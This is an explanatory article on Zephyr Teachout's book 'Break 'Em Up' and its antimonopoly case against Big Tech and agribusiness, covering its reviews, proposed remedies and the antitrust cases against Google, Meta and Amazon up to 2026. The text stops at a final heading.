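# Zephyr Teachout's "Break 'Em Up" (2020) and its case against Big Tech platforms

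## The book, its view of monopoly and its reviews

*Break 'Em Up: Recovering Our Freedom from Big Ag, Big Tech, and Big Money* is a 2020 book by the American law professor Zephyr Teachout about the power of very large companies. Teachout argues that firms such as Google, Facebook, Amazon, Monsanto and Tyson make rules for the people who depend on them, much as a government does, but cannot be voted out. She wants the state to break many of them up and regulate or take over some of the rest.

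Teachout teaches at Fordham University in New York and studies political corruption, the subject of her earlier book *Corruption in America* (2014). She has run for office in New York and lost three times, for governor in 2014, the House of Representatives in 2016 and state attorney general in 2018. Senator Bernie Sanders, who endorsed her in the 2018 race, wrote the foreword to *Break 'Em Up*, as Fordham Law News noted in *New Book by Professor Zephyr Teachout Explores Corporate Threats to Democracy* (2020).

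The publisher, All Points Books, first announced the book for the spring, and the Kirkus Reviews review, *Break 'Em Up* (2020), still lists the publication date as May 19. The publisher then moved the date to July 28, according to its notice on the preview site NetGalley. On July 29, the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified by video to the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee.

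### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law rests on two statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing among rivals, and monopolizing a market or trying to. Being large is not illegal in itself. A court has to find that the company won or kept its position by shutting rivals out, rather than simply by having a better product. The Clayton Act of 1914 can apply before a company has a monopoly. It bars mergers and some practices, such as exclusive dealing, when they may substantially lessen competition.

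Neither act defines competition, and how judges should define it has long been disputed. In the 1960s judges read the laws as a guard against concentration itself. In 1966, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5 percent of the city's grocery sales. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, attacked such rulings in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that Congress had meant the Sherman Act only to serve consumer welfare, and that a merger or practice that neither raised prices nor cut output was probably just efficient. Ronald Reagan's appointees brought this view, known as the consumer welfare standard, into the agencies and the courts in the 1980s, and it has dominated since.

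The consumer welfare standard makes some companies very hard to fault. A search engine is free to use, and a retailer that sells below cost appears to benefit shoppers. Lina Khan made this point about Amazon in a 2017 article that became the best-known text of the anti-monopoly movement. Its members are also called New Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who wrote of a "curse of bigness". They object that a price test misses most of what a dominant company can do to its suppliers, workers and would-be rivals, and to politics. Melamed (2020), in *Antitrust Law and Its Critics*, sorts the debate into three camps: people who think the law is basically fine, people who want tougher enforcement within the consumer welfare standard, and "populist critics" who want to abandon the standard. Teachout belongs to the third camp.

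### Monopoly as a rival government

Teachout calls monopoly "a rival form of government" that is "burrowing its way" into the elected one. She uses "monopoly" more loosely than economists do, counting any company with "so much power that it sets the terms of an interaction" as a monopolist. The New Republic's reviewer quotes this definition along with her reminder that Standard Oil had only 65 percent of the oil market when it was broken up in 1911. The companies she lists as new governments are Amazon, Google, Facebook, Monsanto, AT&T, Verizon, Walmart, Pfizer, Comcast and CVS.

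Teachout explains her reasoning most plainly in interviews. In *Maximum Profits, Maximum Power*, she tells Fitch that the people who run large companies want power as well as money, and that economists who model them as pure profit-seekers have a "nonsense view of human nature". She says someone who sells shoes or frisbees cannot reach most buyers without Amazon, so the seller has to accept the fees and search rankings Amazon sets. She argues that the company is then regulating part of the economy without the openness or elections that make public regulation tolerable.

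In a Slate interview, *Why Zephyr Teachout Wants to Break Up Big Tech* (2020), Mike Pesca asked Teachout why she doesn't call monopolists robber barons, who want to rob but have no wish to rule. She replied that Facebook, Google and Monsanto are "not inside the market, but controlling the market", and granted that no "easy, precise line" divides the two. She conceded to Fitch that the theory still needs work on when a private firm begins to displace public power. This gap matters because a landlord with a standard lease might count as a monopolist by the book's definition, and a statute would need a stricter one.

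Private arbitration is the most literal support for the thesis, because it lets companies run something like courts. A customer or employee who signs an arbitration clause gives up the right to sue and must take any dispute to a private judge, often one the company pays, in a proceeding that is usually secret. The New Republic's reviewer recounts Teachout's history of the practice. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a worker who had lost in union arbitration could still bring a race discrimination claim in federal court. In 1991 it enforced an arbitration agreement against a man who said his firm had fired him for his age. About 2 percent of employment contracts had mandatory arbitration clauses then, compared with more than half of nonunion private-sector contracts now. Teachout objects that the courts treat a signature as a free choice even when every employer in reach offers the same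 clause.

Teachout sees monopoly as a form of government, so she thinks it is a mistake to appeal to monopolies to behave better. In the summer of 2020, when protesters were pressing Facebook to take down posts by Donald Trump, she told Fitch that such appeals treat Facebook as a legitimate governor of speech. She would rather the protesters pressed Congress. She compares the problem to campaign finance, her earlier subject, where capping donations works better than trying to catch each bribe.

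### Chickenization

The book opens with chicken farms. "Chickenization" means making independent producers dependent on one buyer that dictates their methods, terms and pay. Teachout took the word from Christopher Leonard, a journalist whose book *The Meat Racket* she came to know when both were fellows at what became the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. She told Andrew Keen on a Literary Hub podcast that people in the beef and pork trades used the word for the spread of the chicken companies' methods to their own industries.

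Teachout writes in the book that three processors, Tyson, Perdue and Pilgrim's Pride, buy and sell nearly every chicken in the country. She named five to Fitch, adding Koch Foods and Sanderson Farms. The number of buyers in a farmer's own region matters more than the national count, since in most regions there is only one.

The farmer first borrows money, often hundreds of thousands of dollars, to build chicken houses to the processor's design. The New Republic's reviewer gives the example of Mitchell and Karen Crutchfield, a couple from the documentary *Under Contract*, who built six houses and expected to pay them off in ten years. Near the end of that time, the processor told them to upgrade three of the houses, which would have required a new loan of $250,000 to $300,000. They could not do it, the processor canceled their contract, and they went bankrupt.

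A farmer with such a loan can hardly refuse the processor's other terms. The processor supplies the chicks and feed and sets the bedding, lighting, watering and drugs. The farmer's costs are fixed, but the processor decides the pay on delivery, need not tie it to the retail price of chicken, and can pay two neighbors differently. It tells farmers that the plumpest birds earn more per pound. They cannot check this, because the contract forbids them to tell each other their pay and an arbitration clause keeps any dispute private.

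This silence also lets the processor experiment. In the example Teachout gave Fitch, Perdue can send a new feed to 20 farmers and the old one to 400, then compare the results. Chayes (2020), in *Sarah Chayes on Zephyr Teachout and Monopoly*, explains that the families carry the risk, because if the birds come out scrawny, they get lower prices while the company still learns something valuable.

Teachout cares a good deal about what all this does to people's minds. After a bad month, the farmer cannot tell whether the cause was the weather, a mistake or punishment for saying something. Teachout, talking to Keen, called this state "rational paranoia". In the book, an Alabama farmer tells her about getting constant phone calls about suicide. She says economists leave out fear and humiliation. She likes the word "chickenization" partly because "chicken" also means afraid.

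Most of this evidence is contract terms and testimony, which are good evidence of control. The income figures are rougher. The New Republic's reviewer reports that 70 percent of chicken farmers earn poverty wages, and that farmers' share of each dollar spent on food fell from 40 cents in 1985 to about 15 cents. The farmers' share covers all farming, and it would have fallen somewhat anyway as people bought more processed food and restaurant meals.

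Teachout moves from chicken to grain, where farmers buy seed from Monsanto and machines from John Deere and sell to Archer Daniels Midland. She then turns to the city, where Uber's drivers supply the car and bear the risk, while the company sets the pay and keeps the data. According to Gundars Kaupins's summary in *Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, Uber cut drivers' pay once it dominated New York. In Cleveland's account of the argument in *Review of Break 'Em Up, by Zephyr Teachout*, McDonald's treats its franchisees the same way and has even required them to make their staff sign agreements not to work for Burger King. Teachout describes the Amazon marketplace "as a big chicken processor, where all the sellers are chicken farmers", but on a far larger scale.

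The comparison with chicken farming fits some of these cases better than others. A farmer with a mortgaged chicken house has only one possible customer, while a driver can switch to Lyft and a seller can leave Amazon, though the seller would probably lose most of their buyers. The gap in information is almost the same in each case, because one company sees everyone's results and each person who depends on it sees only their own. Some reformers would close the gap by giving people ownership of their data. Teachout told Fitch that this would fail because Tyson would offer the farmer one cent for the data and the farmer would have to accept it, like everything else in the contract.

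### The plan of the book

The main text runs to about 260 pages, with nearly 40 pages of notes. Judging by the order of topics in the blog review *An Anti-Trusting Nature* (2020), the book moves from farming and Uber to Facebook, Amazon and Google, and then to the collapse of newspapers, arbitration, and the super PACs that can spend without limit on elections. Teachout faced these herself in her 2016 race for the House. Cleveland reports from the book that groups with hidden donors massively outspent her and even hired a look-alike to misstate her views. Chapters on race and wages follow. Teachout argues that mergers have wiped out many of the Black-owned businesses that once helped pay for the civil rights movement, and that workers with few possible employers cannot bargain.

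The remedies fill the second half by Kaupins's reckoning and the last third by that of the novelist Cory Doctorow, who reviewed the book on his site Pluralistic (2020). One chapter has the title "No, You Don't Have to Boycott Amazon". Teachout thinks that guilt about shopping keeps people from making political demands, and she told Publishers Weekly in an interview that boycotting these companies "is like boycotting public water". She then turns to the local antitrust leagues of 120 years ago, which numbered in the thousands, and to new laws on mergers, below-cost pricing, unions and drug patents. The next-to-last chapter asks which industries the state should regulate or own because they work better as a single network, fiber-optic lines for instance. An epilogue looks back from 2040 on a Google in 57 pieces, a detail from The Christian Science Monitor's *Will there be a third era of American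 trust-busting?*

### The reviews

Most reviewers liked *Break 'Em Up*. Publishers Weekly called its case "passionate and persuasive", and the Kirkus Reviews reviewer thought it deserved wide attention. The publisher's page also carries endorsements from allies, including Tim Wu, who was Teachout's running mate in 2014, and Barry Lynn, who heads the Open Markets Institute, where she sits on the board. Cleveland, writing in the left-wing economics magazine *Dollars & Sense*, was just as favorable but focused on the politics, arguing that breaking the companies up is simple as an idea but "politically unattainable without a mass movement". Teachout would agree, since the book's stated purpose is to build one. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer worried more about timing, because the pandemic was sending shoppers to Amazon and Walmart just as the book came out, and officials might allow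 mergers to save failing firms.

The bluntest criticism came from an anonymous blog post, *Zephyr Teachout, Break 'Em Up* (2020), which finds her convincing on arbitration and super PACs but "way over the top" on technology. The blogger writes that any shopkeeper would know a 35 percent commission is not excessive, and that a fair account of Google would admit how good its search engine is. Pesca had raised much the same point about Google. Teachout replied that much of what people admire in these companies is "innovation in monopolization", and that Uber took credit for a way of calling taxis that others were already well along in developing.

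Zachary Carter, a biographer of John Maynard Keynes, reviewed the book for The American Prospect together with Lynn's *Liberty from All Masters*. He admired Teachout's account of how the platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, and wrote that "even seasoned Big Tech critics will learn much" from it. He was harshest about Lynn's history, especially the claim that the left-wing economist John Kenneth Galbraith helped bring about the free-market turn. But two of his objections apply to the whole antimonopoly movement.

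One of Carter's objections is that wages stalled and inequality grew from the late 1970s, well before the wave of monopolies that Lynn dates to the late 1990s. He thinks the deeper cause is financialization, the growing hold of finance over the economy and public life, and that monopoly is one of its symptoms. This timing is less of a problem for Teachout than for Lynn, because her account starts with Reagan's appointments in the early 1980s. She also writes that Wall Street was "a driving force behind the gutting of antitrust laws", which is partly in line with Carter's view. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since Carter accepts that breakups, regulation and public ownership also work against financialization.

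His other objection is harder to answer. Carter writes that people vote on child care, health care and jobs, and that, except in farm country, telling them the market will provide these things once the monopolists are gone is a "roundabout electoral project at best". Teachout does not seem to have replied to him, but she had addressed the point before his review appeared. When Pesca asked why not simply raise the minimum wage, she said that she supports a large raise and sees no need to choose. She thinks reforms last only where power is spread widely enough for people to keep demanding them. The book also proposes a single public insurer rather than leaving health care to the market. On whether voters care, she told Publishers Weekly that politicians who take up the cause are tapping "a well of fire", but this is a campaigner's hunch that the results of her own campaigns do little to support.

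Scholars have written little about the book. Kaupins recommended it to academic libraries in a single paragraph that is more summary than evaluation. Free-market writers seem to have criticized the antimonopoly movement rather than the book, as in Brown's (2021) *The Bipartisan Antitrust Crusade Against Big Tech*, written for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, and *A Tale of Two Populisms*, a paper from the American Institute for Economic Research.

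The closest thing to a scholarly rebuttal is an article by Hovenkamp (2026) in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, which cites the book's proposal for legal limits on company size. He credits the movement with drawing public attention to real obstacles to enforcement, but he finds it "simplistic, impulsive, and reckless" as a school of policy and expects it to bring higher prices, worse products and less innovation. Teachout told Fitch that companies this strong would have too much power even if they "shocked us with their low prices". She also disputes the forecast about innovation, and in an interview with Pesca she pointed to the burst of new business that followed the breakup of AT&T. That is one case, and she admits that nobody knows what would follow a breakup of Amazon.

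## How Amazon, Google and Facebook use their power, and the case for breaking them up

Teachout's case against Amazon, Google and Facebook rests on a conflict of interest. Each company runs a service that other businesses can hardly avoid, writes the rules for it, and competes with those businesses on it. She made the argument in legal detail in a submission to the House antitrust subcommittee in April 2020, *Comments of Zephyr Teachout, Fordham Law School*, and again that October in *Testimony of Zephyr Teachout, Fordham Law School*.

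### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon stores and ships goods for outside sellers through Fulfillment by Amazon. In the October testimony, Teachout said the subcommittee's investigation had confirmed that sellers must use the service to get preferred treatment on the marketplace, and that this lets Amazon take an average of 30 percent of each sale. In the submission, she argued that Amazon is winning in shipping by holding rivals back, not by doing the job better. One of her examples is from December 2019, when Amazon stopped sellers from using FedEx's ground service for Prime orders. Amazon blamed late deliveries and lifted the ban a month later. Late deliveries may have been a fair reason, but sellers had no say in the ban, which came in the last days before Christmas.

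Amazon's seller fees have since risen. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, puts them at around half of every dollar a seller earns on the site. Knox is a critic of Amazon, and the figure includes delivery and advertising, some of which sellers would otherwise have to buy elsewhere.

Teachout was more careful about advertising. She told Fitch that there was "some evidence (and much suspicion among suppliers)" that sellers who pay Amazon more rank higher in its search results. Amazon openly sells sponsored places in those results, so payment buys position. It is harder to show whether sellers have any real choice about paying. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states have since alleged that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. That suit concerns how Amazon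 priced ads, not pressure to buy them.

Amazon can also punish a supplier that asks for better terms. Teachout told Fitch that it is willing to delay a publisher's books by two weeks. She did not name the publisher, but the best-known case is Hachette, one of the largest in the world. *Save Books for Democracy*, in The Flaw, recounts how Hachette's talks with Amazon over e-book discounts stalled in 2014. Amazon then stopped taking advance orders for many Hachette titles and let delivery times stretch to weeks. The two companies settled that November, and Hachette kept the right to set its own e-book prices. A small publisher would probably have done worse. When Teachout was pitching *Break 'Em Up*, some literary agents asked her whether she could leave Amazon out.

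Her most striking example is a private patent court, Utility Patent Neutral Evaluation, which Amazon began in 2019. Teachout describes the procedure in a footnote to the submission. A company that thinks a product on the marketplace infringes its patent must deposit $4,000. If the seller does not respond, Amazon removes the product and returns the money. If the seller wants to fight, it also deposits $4,000, and Amazon assigns a patent lawyer to decide the case. Each side files written arguments, but neither can demand documents from the other or appeal the decision. The winner gets its deposit back, and the loser's pays the lawyer. The process takes a few months.

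A seller who loses the dispute also loses Amazon's customers, which IPWatchdog's *The Newest Patent Litigation Venue* (2019) compares to a court injunction. But Teachout goes too far in calling Amazon the "sole arbitrator" of such disputes. The lawyer's decision does not cancel a patent, and either side can still go to court. A small inventor might well prefer Amazon's process, since IPWatchdog estimates that a single challenge before the patent office's tribunal uses up three to five years of a patent's life. Teachout's better point is that Amazon earns money from the sellers whose disputes it referees.

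### Google, Facebook and the market shares

Google has a conflict of interest in search because price-comparison sites depend on it for visitors while it promotes its own shopping service. In "Break 'Em Up", Teachout accuses Google of manipulating its rankings to favor its own listings. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for doing this with its shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The FTC had investigated similar conduct but closed its inquiry in 2013, after concluding that Google's changes to its search results could plausibly have improved them for users. So the two authorities disagreed mostly about whether the practice did harm.

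Teachout stresses that Facebook's rules "can change at any time". A business may spend years building an audience there, then lose it when Facebook changes what people see. Rivals face the same risk. When Twitter launched its video app Vine in 2013, Facebook cut off the feature that let Vine's users find their Facebook friends, and emails later published by a British parliamentary committee show Mark Zuckerberg approving the decision. Facebook also owns Messenger and WhatsApp, which might otherwise compete with each other and with the social network.

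Teachout supports these claims with market shares. She writes that Google has 90 percent of search and that its Android system runs 85 percent of smartphones, though the Android figure matches the global market and not the United States, where iPhones had about half the market. She puts Facebook's share of social media worldwide at about 65 percent, excluding Instagram and WhatsApp. That number comes from StatCounter, which counts the visits that social networks send to other websites, so it is a poor measure of how people divide their time among networks.

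The figure for Amazon is the weakest. Teachout writes that Amazon controlled "a majority of online sales" before the pandemic. The research firm eMarketer had estimated its share of US online sales at nearly half, but cut that to about 38 percent in June 2019, after Jeff Bezos disclosed how much of Amazon's sales came from outside sellers. In October 2020, the House subcommittee's staff argued that such estimates were too low and that 50 percent or more was more credible. A majority was at the high end of the estimates. Even a campaign page against Amazon, Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, now gives a lower figure, 37.6 percent.

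Even at 38 percent, Amazon's share was more than six times that of Walmart, the runner-up, so the difference hardly matters to a seller of frisbees. It matters more in court, because judges rarely find that a company has a monopoly when it holds less than half of a market.

### One line of business

Teachout's main remedy is a line-of-business rule, under which Congress would make each of the largest technology companies choose a primary business and leave all the others. Her model is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from underwriting and trading securities. J.P. Morgan chose to stay a commercial bank, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the separation in 1999. Teachout also cites an old ban on telephone companies selling video programming in their own territories.

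The submission leaves open which companies would be covered. Teachout suggests a test based on revenue, the collection and sale of data, and the number of consumers a company reaches. The only number she offers comes from a California bill, which defined a big marketplace as one that sells other companies' goods and has more than 200 million active customer accounts. That definition fits Amazon, but Congress would need another for a search engine or a social network.

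She is more specific about what the companies would lose, and she lengthened the list in October.

| Company | What it would give up, April submission | Added in the October testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Warehousing and delivery for sellers, lending | Its own-brand goods |
| Google | Google Shopping | YouTube, Google Flights |
| Facebook | Messenger, WhatsApp | |
| Apple | | Apps that compete with others in its store |

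Lending is on the list because Teachout thinks Amazon uses its loans to control how sellers behave. Instagram is not on the list, and Facebook could argue that it belongs to the same line of business because both are social networks. Congress or a court would therefore have to undo Facebook's purchase of Instagram some other way.

The main practical difficulty with the rule is defining a line of business. Teachout lists messaging and social networking as separate businesses, but many people use them as one. Google Maps could count as part of search or as a separate product. Supermarkets have sold their own brands next to other companies' for more than a century. The breakup of AT&T gives some idea of what would follow. The 1982 settlement barred the new regional telephone companies from several lines of business, including long-distance calls, and a federal judge then spent more than a decade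 ruling on their requests for exceptions.

Critics also expect the rule to destroy efficiencies. Amazon can promise quick delivery partly because it runs its own store, warehouses and delivery vans. In a 2020 letter to the same subcommittee, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a group of antitrust economists and lawyers warned that radical changes to antitrust law were "unsupported by the evidence" and would hurt consumers. Teachout answers that independent warehouses and carriers would compete to deliver sellers' goods if Amazon stopped shutting them out. That is plausible, but she doesn't estimate how the change would affect prices or delivery times. In *Why Zephyr Teachout Wants to Break Up Big Tech*, she promised only that a "flowering" would follow.

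A milder remedy would let the companies keep their businesses but forbid them to favor their own products. Singer (2021), an economist who testified to the subcommittee, wanted two bills, one to separate the businesses and one to ban discrimination, with separation available as a penalty. Teachout doubts that a ban alone would work. In the October testimony she points to Apple, which removed parental-control apps from its store when it introduced its own similar feature. Apple said it was worried about children's privacy, but later let the apps back in without privacy changes. Under a ban, a regulator would have to see through such excuses every time, whereas a company that owns no competing app has no reason to make them. This seems to me the best argument for separation, and it is strongest where the businesses are easy to tell apart.

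### The Supreme Court decisions she wants to undo

Teachout also wants Congress to overturn about 40 years of Supreme Court decisions. She cites the Civil Rights Act of 1991 as a precedent, because it reversed several 1989 rulings on job discrimination.

*Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) is about predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out a rival. The cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of doing this to Liggett's cheap generic brands, and a jury awarded Liggett nearly $50 million. The trial judge threw out the award, and the Supreme Court agreed. It held that a plaintiff must prove both that the prices were below cost and that the company had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses later by charging more. The justices worried that an easier test would discourage companies from making ordinary price cuts.

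Teachout's example of the harm is Diapers.com. Evidence from the House investigation showed that Amazon was prepared to lose $200 million to drive the site, then its main rival in baby goods, out of business. Amazon bought the site's parent company in 2010 and closed the site in 2017. Under *Brooke Group*, a plaintiff would have to show how Amazon could win the $200 million back, most obviously by raising the price of diapers. But Amazon might recover it by selling everything else to parents who stay, or by getting the next rival to sell sooner, and these gains are real but very hard to prove. Teachout thinks Amazon might never have tried to buy the company if *Brooke Group* had been decided the other way.

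*Ohio v. American Express* (2018) concerned contracts that stopped shops from steering customers to cheaper credit cards. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for American Express. It reasoned that a card network serves shops and cardholders in a single transaction, so the states had to show harm to the two groups taken together. Higher fees for shops were not enough, since those fees might pay for cardholders' rewards. Amazon could similarly defend high seller fees by pointing to free delivery for shoppers.

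Teachout writes that the decision "at worst" gave every technology platform immunity from scrutiny. Platforms have not gained that immunity. The Court limited the rule to platforms that handle a simultaneous transaction between two sides, and Google later lost two monopoly cases. In one of them, the judge rejected Google's attempt to rely on the decision.

### New law or old law?

In the submission, Teachout answers the subcommittee's question about existing laws by saying "they are inadequate". She argues that suing one company at a time would take too long even if the agencies were more aggressive. Later that year, Future Hindsight's *The New Robber Barons*, the write-up of a podcast interview with her, reported her view as nearly the opposite, saying that a vigilant FTC chair could break up Google, Amazon and Facebook "without a single new piece of legislation".

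That is the website's paraphrase, which may simplify what she said. Her October testimony falls in between. She "fervently" supports agencies using their existing powers, but says that Congress is ultimately responsible. One could also believe that the statutes allow breakups but that today's judges will not order them. Still, readers would expect lawsuits to be enough from the interview but not from the submission.

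The submission has so far proved more accurate. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has now failed in all three of its attempts to break up a major technology company.

### Two losses for Google and no breakup

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine. He put Google's share at about 90 percent, as Teachout had. But the ruling does not support her complaint about Google's own listings. Some states had argued that Google's treatment of specialist sites such as Yelp and Expedia was also illegal, but Mehta dismissed that claim before trial for lack of evidence that it had harmed competition.

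The government asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025. Kahn and Oreskovic (2025), in *Judge rules Google must share some search data*, report that he instead banned exclusive deals for Google's search engine and its Gemini AI, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. According to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025), generative AI played a key role in the decision because Mehta saw AI companies as a new threat to Google's dominance, which made him less willing to intervene heavily in the market.

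Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thought the judge was right not to order a breakup. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that opposes breakups, correctly predicted that the same legal standards would also protect Google's advertising business and Meta, Facebook's parent company. The search case is still on appeal. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the whole verdict thrown out.

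The second case is a closer match for Teachout's theory, which accuses the platforms of running markets, competing in them and skewing the rules. When someone opens a news site, software called an ad server offers the empty space for sale and an exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owns the leading product at both stages. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had monopolized both markets and illegally tied the two products together. She also found that it had written auction rules that favored itself. Under one of them, "Last Look", Google's exchange could see the best rival bid before making its own.

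Brinkema nevertheless decided in September 2026 that a forced sale was "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). Montoya (2026) explains her reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought a breakup would be complex, noted that no buyer had committed, and believed that rules on conduct could achieve the same result. She also wrote that AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising, although she accepted that it had affected the ad market less than it had affected search. Google must let rival exchanges connect to its ad server on equal terms and share auction data with them for six years, rather than the 15 the government had requested.

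Montoya, who wanted a breakup, objects that AI has so far strengthened Google's hold on search. Google is a leading AI developer and has put Gemini into its search engine, so the judges may well have been wrong to treat AI mainly as a source of competition. The order will test Teachout's doubts about conduct rules. The government had shown that each time Google dropped a policy its customers disliked, it found another way to favor itself. If that happens again under a court-appointed monitor, her case for separation will look much stronger. Google has appealed, and the Justice Department has left open an appeal of its own.

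### Meta wins

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta is not a monopoly. The case depended on how to define the market. The FTC proposed "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as the only sizable competitor. Boasberg thought the market also included TikTok and YouTube, because most of what people now watch on Facebook and Instagram is video from strangers. He noted that people moved between these apps when one was unavailable, as when India banned TikTok in 2020. Meta says in its appeal brief that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

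This is the clearest setback for Teachout's account. In the Slate interview, Pesca had asked her whether Amazon's rise against Walmart showed that even enormous companies can be challenged, and she said no. TikTok later challenged Facebook in roughly the way Pesca had in mind. But Boasberg had to decide whether Meta has a monopoly today, not whether it had one when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The case also did not address Teachout's charge that Facebook can rewrite its rules at will, and a company can have that power over a small business without legally being a monopoly. The FTC asked the appeals court in October 2026 to reinstate the case.

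### Amazon's trial and the bills in Congress

The FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, under Lina Khan, and 19 states are now part of the case. The agency alleges much of what Teachout described in 2020. It says Amazon penalizes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere by moving them down in its search results or removing the button that lets shoppers buy with one click. It also says sellers need Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime. Teachout had told Fitch that Amazon in effect sets the price of a seller's goods, since shoppers who see shoes for $50 on Amazon will not pay $60 on the seller's own site. The conduct the FTC alleges would be worse for shoppers, because a seller who fears the penalty may raise prices elsewhere to match Amazon's.

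None of this has gone to trial yet. Amazon asked the court in October 2026 to dismiss part of the case, and a trial without a jury is scheduled for March 29, 2027, in Seattle, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. That date could slip, because Amazon also faces a trial in California and is arguing with the FTC over which should come first, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports. How the court defines the market will matter here too. The FTC will want a market limited to large online stores, while Amazon says it competes with every shop in the country.

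Congress came closest to Teachout's rule in June 2021, when the House Judiciary Committee approved the Ending Platform Monopolies Act by 21 votes to 20. The bill would have barred companies worth at least $600 billion with 50 million monthly users in the United States from owning businesses that gave them a reason to favor their own products. It was narrower than a rule limiting each platform to a single line of business, since a company could have kept any sideline that created no such conflict. A milder bill against self-preferencing, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 16–6 in January 2022. Neither bill got a floor vote before that Congress ended, and as of December 2026 no line-of-business rule for platforms has become law.

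## Targeted advertising, the proposed ban and regulation as utilities

A Facebook without Messenger or WhatsApp would still earn its money from targeted advertising, ads chosen for each person using data collected about them. Teachout thinks targeted advertising needs its own law, in addition to the line-of-business rule. She and the law professor K. Sabeel Rahman proposed one in a February 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and she repeated the proposal in her submission to Congress that April.

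### From ad sales to angry posts

Teachout argues that platforms profit from tracking what people read, buy and say because advertisers pay more to reach those who are likely to respond. Platforms also profit when people stay longer, because they can show more ads and collect more data. Inflammatory posts hold people's attention and get more shares, so platforms put them first. Meanwhile, the money that advertisers spend on Facebook and Google no longer goes to newspapers.

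Meta is open about the first two steps. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that revenue depends on "engaging experiences" and on how well the company makes money from them. Changes to Facebook that quarter raised views of ordinary posts and videos by 7 percent and brought the largest revenue gain from Facebook product launches in two years. Improved ad models, which can use longer records of each person's behavior, raised clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5 percent.

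Seeking attention can lead Facebook to promote angry posts even if no one at the company wants them. Simons and Ghosh (2020) explain in *Utilities for Democracy* that Facebook may have several thousand posts to choose from when someone opens the site. Hundreds of models each predict one thing, such as the chance that this person will click on a post or share it, and the software combines the predictions to rank the posts. If angry posts get more shares, they rank higher. Other models lower the ranking of probable hate speech and misinformation, so the two sets of models partly work against each other.

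Rahman and Teachout list five harmful features of public debate on these platforms. People have to accept surveillance to take part. The platforms try to keep them there as long as possible, favor inflammatory posts, and can change the rules at any time. They also show each person something different, even though the space feels shared. In the submission, Teachout adds a sixth, that Facebook and Google take the ad revenue that used to pay for journalism. As an example of how platforms favor inflammatory posts, she also says Facebook will probably promote an obscene rant about the mayor, while a post raising concerns about how the town is building a bridge will probably reach nobody.

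### The library and the ban

Rahman and Teachout blame the business model rather than individual posts, and they explain why by imagining a public library funded by targeted ads. It would try to keep visitors there for hours and would record every page they turned, and some visitors would hesitate to pick up a pamphlet against the government. It would put the most outrageous books by the door because those made the most money. Removing one bad book from the display would achieve little, since the next most outrageous one would replace it. They expect equally little from content moderation, including the independent board that Facebook was then setting up to review its decisions about posts.

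Under their remedy, a company that runs essential infrastructure could not build it on surveillance or fund it with targeted ads. Neither the essay nor the submission precisely defines "essential" or specifies how narrow an ad's audience must be for the ad to count as targeted. The American Economic Liberties Project, an allied group, offers a test for "essential" in *Addressing Facebook and Google's Harms Through a Regulated Competition Approach* (2020). It would regulate a service that is large enough to be a community's infrastructure and has fewer than three reasonable alternatives.

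The ban would be public utility regulation, which lets private owners run essential services but requires them to follow rules such as equal access and fair prices. Rahman and Teachout group the ban with the rules that limit how owners can earn money. Their oldest precedent is the Postal Service Act of 1792. Before the Revolution, the British Crown's postmaster would refuse to deliver newspapers sympathetic to the rebels, and Congress wanted a post office open to every paper.

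They also cite the Telegraph Act of 1866, which they present as Congress's answer to Western Union after it bought more than 500 rivals. The act is a poor example because Western Union absorbed its two main competitors that same year and dominated the business for decades. The act let any telegraph company run wires along post roads and gave the government an option to buy the lines, but a general duty of equal treatment came only with the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, which Teachout adds to her list in her 2023 *Nation* article, *The Big Unfriendly Tech Giants*.

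None of these laws stopped a company from using what it knew about its customers to make money. The American Economic Liberties Project cites a closer precedent, the federal rules that keep phone companies from using customers' calling records for marketing.

Rahman and Teachout call breakups "both essential and insufficient". A separate Instagram would compete with Facebook for the same advertisers and would have the same reasons to track people. Rahman and Teachout also see some value in large networks, since people want to be where their friends are. They would use breakups to remove conflicts of interest and utility rules to govern any large networks that remain.

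### What a user is worth

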